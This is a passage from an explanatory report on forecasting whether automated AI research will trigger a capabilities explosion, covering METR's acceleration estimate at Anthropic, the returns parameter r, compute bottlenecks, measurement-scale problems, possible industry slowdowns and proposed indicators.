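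The third method in the table is relevant to the earlier estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each extra point on the capability index raised research productivity too little for progress to keep accelerating. That estimate averages over models released since February 2025. Lifland and colleagues argue that the gain per point must have risen recently, because otherwise AI could not have produced the acceleration that METR reported. They infer this from METR's estimate, and nobody has measured the gain directly.

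The last method is to discard the simulation runs that do not match METR's estimate and see when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in the rest. In Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs have AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Half of the runs that match METR's estimate reach the Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. In the typical matching run, AI systems already have the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

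This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the simulation is basically sound and only some of its settings were wrong. But runs in which AI is already as useful as METR found are unusual, and they may match the observation for the wrong reason. When Lifland and colleagues also required the acceleration to be only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth. They gave more than one reason to treat the February date with caution, and their own forecasts also rely on the simpler methods.

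They considered different settings and changes to the simulation's structure to explain why it had been wrong, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One possible cause is a change they made in December 2025, when they lowered the speed-up they expected from AI before full automation. That speed-up turned out to be larger than they had predicted. They revised the simulation again before August, so the December change may not explain the whole error. Until they know the cause, the new dates depend mostly on the assumption that a recent trend will continue.

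### Slower forecasts, and what they are about

Several forecasts from the same period look much more cautious, but none of those in the next table gives a probability of acceleration.

| Source | Forecast | Made |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Human-level AI: median year 2050 (superforecasters: 2047), if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting platforms, combined | Human-level AI: 50% by 2030 | By December 2025 |
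| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | AI able to build its own successor: 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 |
| Naam | Real tasks that AI can complete are much shorter than forecasters assume | Data to October 2026 |

The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition of human-level AI requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI could automate AI research years before meeting it. The panel answered six months before METR's report, so its dates do not reflect that report. When they answered, the panellists already expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier.

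The figure from Metaculus and Manifold, which AI Futures cited in December 2025, is also older than the report. By most standards it does not predict slow progress, and at the time it was earlier than the date from AI Futures' own simulation. AI Futures compared it with a 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the survey defined the milestone. That difference of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

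The workplace records that Naam compared with forecasts are the most recent data suggesting slower progress. If AI's performance at real work lags as far behind its test results as he argues, the first stage of the AI Futures simulation starts from a misleading trend, because it uses METR's time horizon to determine when coding is automated. He does not blame the forecasters, because they had no workplace data to use, and he calls some of their predictions stunningly accurate.

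Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research had noticed the same gap but judged it less serious. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that AI systems' time horizon was two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tests, and that the gap was not growing quickly. Naam's newer figures, for June to October, suggest otherwise. His evidence does little to weaken METR's finding on acceleration, though, because an AI assistant can speed up people's research without completing long projects alone.

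### Who was surprised

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI than overestimated it. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute designed questions for its panel around the idea that AI-driven research could cause a capabilities explosion. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a test of very hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

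A commenter pointed out that the programming score was based on only 15 problems. When the question was asked, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14 percent corresponds to about two problems, so it was off by about three. That is still a clear miss, but a less dramatic one than it sounds when a model reaches a 2030 forecast almost five years early.

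Predictions of how much AI would speed up research have erred in both directions. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* forecasters once graded their scenario and found that AI's contribution to research was only 17 percent of what they had predicted for that date. The scenario's overall score was 65 percent, mostly because of benchmark results and data-centre construction. The revenue of leading AI companies was 80 percent of the prediction and later overtook it. By November 2026 the forecasters thought that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario, so either it had grown extremely quickly or their earlier estimate was too low.

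Others were surprised in the same direction. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Greenblatt had already corrected one underestimate that year. He had thought AI systems' time horizon on easily checked programming tasks would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, and he began to expect faster progress when it turned out to be around 20 times as long.

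The record does not support trusting the forecasters who expected the fastest progress over the others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted 2025 developments slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform research or the economy, so accurate benchmark forecasts are weak evidence about the timing of that change.

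After METR's report, forecasters revised their views by very different amounts. Lifland's median moved about three years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, went further, saying in a personal capacity that he saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. By contrast, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

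Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed predictions as outliers even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, most of whom still expect such risks to be a few years away. These people belong to a small community, and many read the same report in the same week, so their revised predictions are not all independent evidence. One sceptic of an explosion replied that the report "is missing too much" to be convincing, but some other sceptics have partly changed their minds.

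thezvi also complains that forecasters should have revised their views months earlier, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 for its overall speed-up in September. That is fair as far as the pace of progress is concerned. What METR added was mainly an outside check on the pace and an estimate of how much of it was due to AI. The AI Futures authors needed the estimate of AI's share to calculate their 1.7.

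## Why the likelihood is hard to judge

By November 2026, forecasters knew more about the pace of AI research than ever, but they still gave very different odds of a capabilities explosion. More data will settle part of this disagreement, but the rest will probably persist because the data come from a period unlike the one forecasters want to predict, and because people dispute how to measure progress.

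### Small differences in r

Fully automated research keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so a modest change in the estimate can greatly change the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that r is 1.2, and she is 90 percent sure that it lies within a factor of two of that, between 0.6 and 2.4. If her uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), she should put the chance that r exceeds 1 at about 67 percent. A colleague whose best guess is 0.9, with the same relative uncertainty, should put it at about 40 percent. They would disagree about whether r is more likely than not to exceed 1, and neither could show that the other is wrong.

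The table gives the chance that r exceeds 1 for several best guesses.

| 90% range around the best guess | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.2 | Under 1% | 17% | 95% | Over 99% |
| Within a factor of 2 | 11% | 40% | 67% | 94% |
| Within a factor of 4 | 27% | 45% | 59% | 78% |

The outer columns are close to Ho and Whitfill's estimates for language models before and after they correct for a fixed supply of chips. In the middle row, that correction alone lowers the result from 94 to 11 percent.

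Forethought also had to choose the shape of the distribution. Its simulation used log-uniform distributions, in which every doubling within the chosen range is equally likely. With r between 0.4 and 3.6, the chance that it exceeds 1 is ln(3.6) / ln(9), or 58 percent. Lowering both ends of the range by a quarter, to 0.3 and 2.7, would reduce this to 45 percent.

However, whether r is just above or just below 1 matters much only in the long run. If λ is 0.6, an r of 1.05 raises the pace of progress by about a fifth over ten doublings of software efficiency, and an r of 0.95 lowers it by about a fifth. Over the first few years, these two cases are nearly the same, so a forecast for that period depends mostly on the initial jump from automation. The evidence on that jump comes partly from a survey of five researchers.

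### Years in which everything grew at once

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, but companies also bought far more chips in the years studied. Chan and colleagues warn that such an estimate may count gains from extra compute as software gains, or include software gains that were possible only because compute was growing. For example, if software efficiency doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of research effort, the estimate of r would be 1.5. If half of those doublings depended on growing compute, r would be 0.75 once the supply of chips stopped growing.

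Research effort is also hard to count. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that a count of papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections (shortcuts between a network's layers), which owe much to work on computer vision. A count of OpenAI's own staff and chips also misses the academic research the company draws on. Staff and compute probably grew more slowly at universities than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. However, outside ideas may be less useful to a leading company if they do not work in very large models.

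When software efficiency and research effort both grow at constant rates, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data, but not either value separately. The three cases below therefore fit the same history equally well. Each assumes full automation, a first doubling in four months and no other bottleneck.

| λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 54 months |
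| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 28 months |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 15 months |

Even a perfect measurement of r from such data would leave open whether the explosion took just over a year or more than four.

The estimates also use training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply a company can run its models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware explains part of this. Nobody knows whether extra research effort improves training efficiency and running efficiency equally.

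These errors push estimates of r in different directions. Leaving out post-training, as most estimates do, makes r too low. Errors in opposite directions would cancel out only if they were about the same size, and researchers have not measured most of them.

### No company has automated all its research

The evidence about fully automated laboratories comes from laboratories staffed by people. Applying a formula such as Whitfill and Wu's to millions of AI researchers means assuming that it still holds far outside the range of the data.

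Formulas that give similar results within that range can give very different results beyond it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which labour substitutes for compute slightly less well than in the borderline case, so that σ in the earlier formula is about 0.83 instead of 1. The table shows how much research effort grows in each case when labour grows but the supply of chips stays fixed, assuming labour and compute have equal weight.

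| Growth in labour | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.40-fold | 1.41-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| A million-fold | 24-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Unlimited | 32-fold | Unlimited |

If a company doubled its staff, the two formulas would differ by about 1 percent, too little for the company to tell them apart using noisy data. After automation, they would differ by a factor of about 40. Epoch AI, quoted in the same work, knew of no good estimate of how well research labour can replace experiments.

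Forecasters also lack data on how many extra researchers a gain in ability is worth. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. If ability matters much more than the number of researchers, r is higher than the estimates suggest. But if the equation also measured progress by intelligence instead of efficiency, past progress might turn out to be much slower, which would lower r.

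Automation will probably be gradual, so forecasters can correct some of their errors along the way. As AI systems take over more of the work, each year's data will come from companies closer to full automation. METR's finding at Anthropic has already shown that one model predicted too little acceleration. But the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest for AI systems, so a model that correctly predicts the effect of automating 90 percent of the work may still be wrong about the last 10 percent.

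### Acceleration looks steady at first

Suppose that full automation has happened, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. After three doublings, efficiency has risen eightfold and the growth rate by about half. The three doublings take about ten and a half months, compared with 12 at a steady rate, so the accelerating company is only six weeks ahead. A delayed release or a badly chosen benchmark could easily hide that difference.

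In this example, the pace doubles after about 15 months and reaches ten times its original level about a year after that. Whenever growth follows this equation with r above 1, the pace has doubled by the halfway point between the start and the date when the equation gives infinite progress. An observer who waits for a clear doubling has therefore used up half of that time. Limits on chips or training time would stretch the second half, but the observer could not tell from the curve alone by how much.

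Early signs are weak even when they turn out to be right. METR's original report noted that time horizons might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate rested on only six data points, though METR's 2026 update supported it.

Other early signs can be misleading. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examines the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google. It looks close to a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This is largely because Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and makes up a rising share of the total.

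For example, if one company has 90 percent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 10 percent and grows tenfold, the total grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Total growth speeds up even though each company's growth rate stays the same. Todd notes that the industry would really be accelerating if Anthropic kept growing tenfold after it had become the larger company.

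The 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's index also depends on the comparison period. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 percent higher than the rate measured in those years, the speed-up would be about 1.6-fold.

Besides the shape of the curve, forecasters can look at its causes, such as how much of the research AI systems do and whether researchers get more done with them. If these rise before capabilities do, they give an earlier warning. METR looked at such causes at Anthropic, but its result depends on how it weighed many uncertain pieces of evidence.

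### A scale without a natural unit

To tell whether progress has sped up, one has to compare this year's gain with the gain some years ago. This is much harder for ability than for temperature, where a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. A student who scores 60 percent on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 40 percent, but she is not one and a half times as good, and nobody can say whether the next 20 points would be an equal improvement.

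The Epoch Capabilities Index has evenly spaced points because its formula assumes an S-shaped curve of the same form for every benchmark. On any benchmark, a rise from 27 to 50 percent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 73 percent. If different benchmarks follow differently shaped curves, the scores can still rank the models but no longer show how far apart they are. A bend in the graph could then come from the scale instead of the models.

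The time horizon is measured in hours, but having a unit does not solve the problem. The horizon has risen in fairly straight lines on a logarithmic axis, but it curves steeply upwards when plotted in plain hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about twelve. Measured in hours, that one new version was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Hardly anyone believes this, so forecasters prefer the logarithmic axis, but that choice does not follow from the data.

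A scale can therefore create a false acceleration, and several scales can do so at once. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Three measures that agree would normally be strong evidence, but these three may have the same flaw:

- **The capability index.** People write benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their day. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and problems with several steps, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The newer benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as those from before 2024. The index may have shifted towards what the new models did best just as they appeared.
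- **The time horizon.** METR's tests combine very short software tasks with much longer ones, and the trend bends upwards at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks. Long tasks magnify small differences. If one model completes each step correctly 95 percent of the time and another 98 percent, they differ by three points on a one-step task. On a task with 20 steps, they succeed 36 and 67 percent of the time. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden acceleration once the tests become longer.
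- **The mathematics index.** Only one of its benchmarks is from before 2024, and it separates models less sharply than the newer ones.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, uses one set of similar tasks throughout, so it has no join between old and new tests. It showed no acceleration, which is what we would expect if the joins caused the acceleration in the other measures.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Epoch's own explanation, that developers have not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, also fits the result. Models and tests changed at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the timing which one changed the trends. The change in tests around 2024 also does not explain the faster progress at Anthropic since October 2025, which would need another, more recent change.

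A scale can also distort the apparent speed of progress only so much. Tests that are 1.5 times as sharp might make steady progress look 1.5 times as fast, but they could not plausibly make it look ten times as fast, so a full explosion would show up on almost any scale. The present dispute, however, is about whether Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 1.4 or 2, and a 1.5-fold distortion would matter a great deal to that question.

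Some measures have a natural unit. Algorithmic efficiency is measured in training compute, which is a count of calculations, so it avoids the problem as long as people can agree when two models perform equally well. Revenue is in dollars, and a doubling means the same thing at every level. But revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly companies adopt AI. Todd thinks revenue is more likely to understate the value of AI than to overstate it, because open-source competitors hold prices down.

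### Evidence that companies hold

Much of the data that would help already exists inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues say that to estimate r properly, researchers need to know how a company divides its research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Companies rarely publish this breakdown. Chan and colleagues also say that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what companies must report.

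The companies also have an interest in the answer. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Faster progress may impress investors, but it may also alarm governments and bring the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. Readers therefore cannot correct for the company's interests just by adjusting every published figure downwards.

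Secrecy makes it hard even to know what evidence is missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Giving independent reviewers access is a good way to address part of this problem, because they have no shares to sell and can contradict the company, as METR did in May 2026 when it found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has argued that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture, and the company has promised to let outside evaluators work inside it.

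But access does not remove the uncertainty. METR and Anthropic still disagreed about Anthropic's July models. METR's full assessment also covered only Anthropic, so anyone judging the whole field has to guess how similar OpenAI and Google are.

### Which precedent to use

When direct evidence is weak, people reason from similar cases, and the choice of case can largely determine the conclusion.

**Past technologies** suggest that an explosion is unlikely. Chan and colleagues point to computer chips, farming and drug development, where researchers needed more and more labour to keep up the same rate of progress. For decades, engineers have also used better chips to help design new ones without setting off an explosion.

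The economy normally grows by a few percent a year, so a forecaster who starts from this precedent will find a doubling every few months extraordinary.

**Recent AI progress** makes the same doubling look ordinary. Training efficiency for language models already doubles every several months, and a forecaster who extends the trends of the last few years will expect them to continue unless there is a reason for them to stop.

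Chan and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it takes over a growing share of the research itself. If they are right, the older cases are still good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but much weaker evidence about what happens when every improvement increases the number of researchers, because none of those cases involved that.

A forecaster who cannot decide between precedents can average the probabilities they suggest. If past technologies suggest a 5 percent chance of an explosion and recent AI progress suggests 50 percent, equal weights give 27.5 percent. That figure is reasonable for placing a bet, but it mostly reflects how much the forecaster trusts each comparison. Another forecaster with the same facts who gave past technologies 80 percent of the weight would get 14 percent.

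People also read the same question differently. In METR's survey, the experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant human-level AI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this. Some of the disagreement between the two groups may therefore have been about what scenario the question described.

More concrete questions, such as the survey's question about month-long research projects, may reduce such misunderstandings. But wording probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because some superforecasters remained sceptical even when they assumed AI could replace human researchers.

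### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Progress also depends on what companies and governments decide. The forecast for 2027 by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they call for one in the same post. If their forecast persuades enough people, it will not come true, even if it was right about what would have happened otherwise.

This possibility is no longer remote. In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

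Two people who agree about the technology can give substantially different forecasts if they disagree about the chance of a slowdown. Suppose both think the chance of an explosion by a certain date is 50 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one. If the first person puts the chance of a slowdown at 30 percent, their overall probability is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10, or 38 percent. If the second puts it at 60 percent, theirs is 26 percent.

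A slowdown would also make it harder to learn from the outcome. If progress levelled off in 2027, a graph of capabilities would look much the same whether companies had held back or run out of good ideas, so both sides of the debate could claim to have been right.

So far, calls to slow down seem to have had little effect on the measured pace. Amodei made his appeal while METR was examining Anthropic, and METR concluded that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Competition gives every company a reason to keep going, and Chan and colleagues think any agreement to slow down would need tools for verifying compliance. For now, a forecaster might reasonably apply only a small discount for a possible slowdown. The size of that discount depends on politics and can't be determined from an estimate of r.

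### Experiments and measurements that would help

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from statistics on past progress, and would now learn more from experiments. They propose three kinds of experiments.

The first experiment would separate the effects of data and algorithms, which are hard to tell apart because both improved at the same time. Researchers would train models with different combinations of older and newer algorithms and data, then measure how much each contributes. If better data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-driven explosion less likely.

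In the second experiment, an organisation would randomly assign different compute budgets to its researchers and compare how much they improve the software. Random assignment matters because the best researchers normally get the most chips, which makes it hard to tell whether their skill or the chips produced the result. The experiment would show how well people can make progress when compute is scarce. It would still involve human researchers, so it would only narrow the gap between existing data and full automation.

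The third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips would slow automated researchers much less. But the final test requires a training run as large as the leading companies' own, which few organisations can afford.

Ho and Whitfill do not expect these experiments to settle the question, since researchers would still have to interpret the results with imperfect models. A commenter on their post doubts that the experiments are feasible and would rather study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty learning on the job. Researchers would learn more from that about when full automation might arrive, and less about whether progress would accelerate afterwards.

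Regular measurements could also help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies, governments or independent groups could track. Several of these indicators relate directly to the difficulties above.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Difficulty it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed to train and to run models of a given ability | Whether software progress is speeding up | Estimates of r ignore running costs, and capability scales lack a unit |
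| Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on research tasks | Whether people still improve the result | No data exist from full automation |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Early acceleration looks steady |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether companies need fewer people, and whether AI helps some far more than others | Research effort is hard to count |
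| Division of compute between uses | Whether more of it goes to running AI systems inside the company | The data needed to estimate r are secret |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | The data needed to estimate r are secret |

None of these indicators is conclusive alone. For example, a company's compute share could rise because chips became more expensive, and its headcount could fall because it was short of money. Trials of mixed teams are costly, and their results are hard to compare over time because the human participants differ. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore recommends using the indicators together.

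The last three items in the table are among the easiest to collect. Independent groups could begin to estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. A company that considers its figures too sensitive to publish could report them confidentially to a government, which might then release industry totals. These totals would help outsiders estimate r, but they could hide an acceleration that had begun at only one company.
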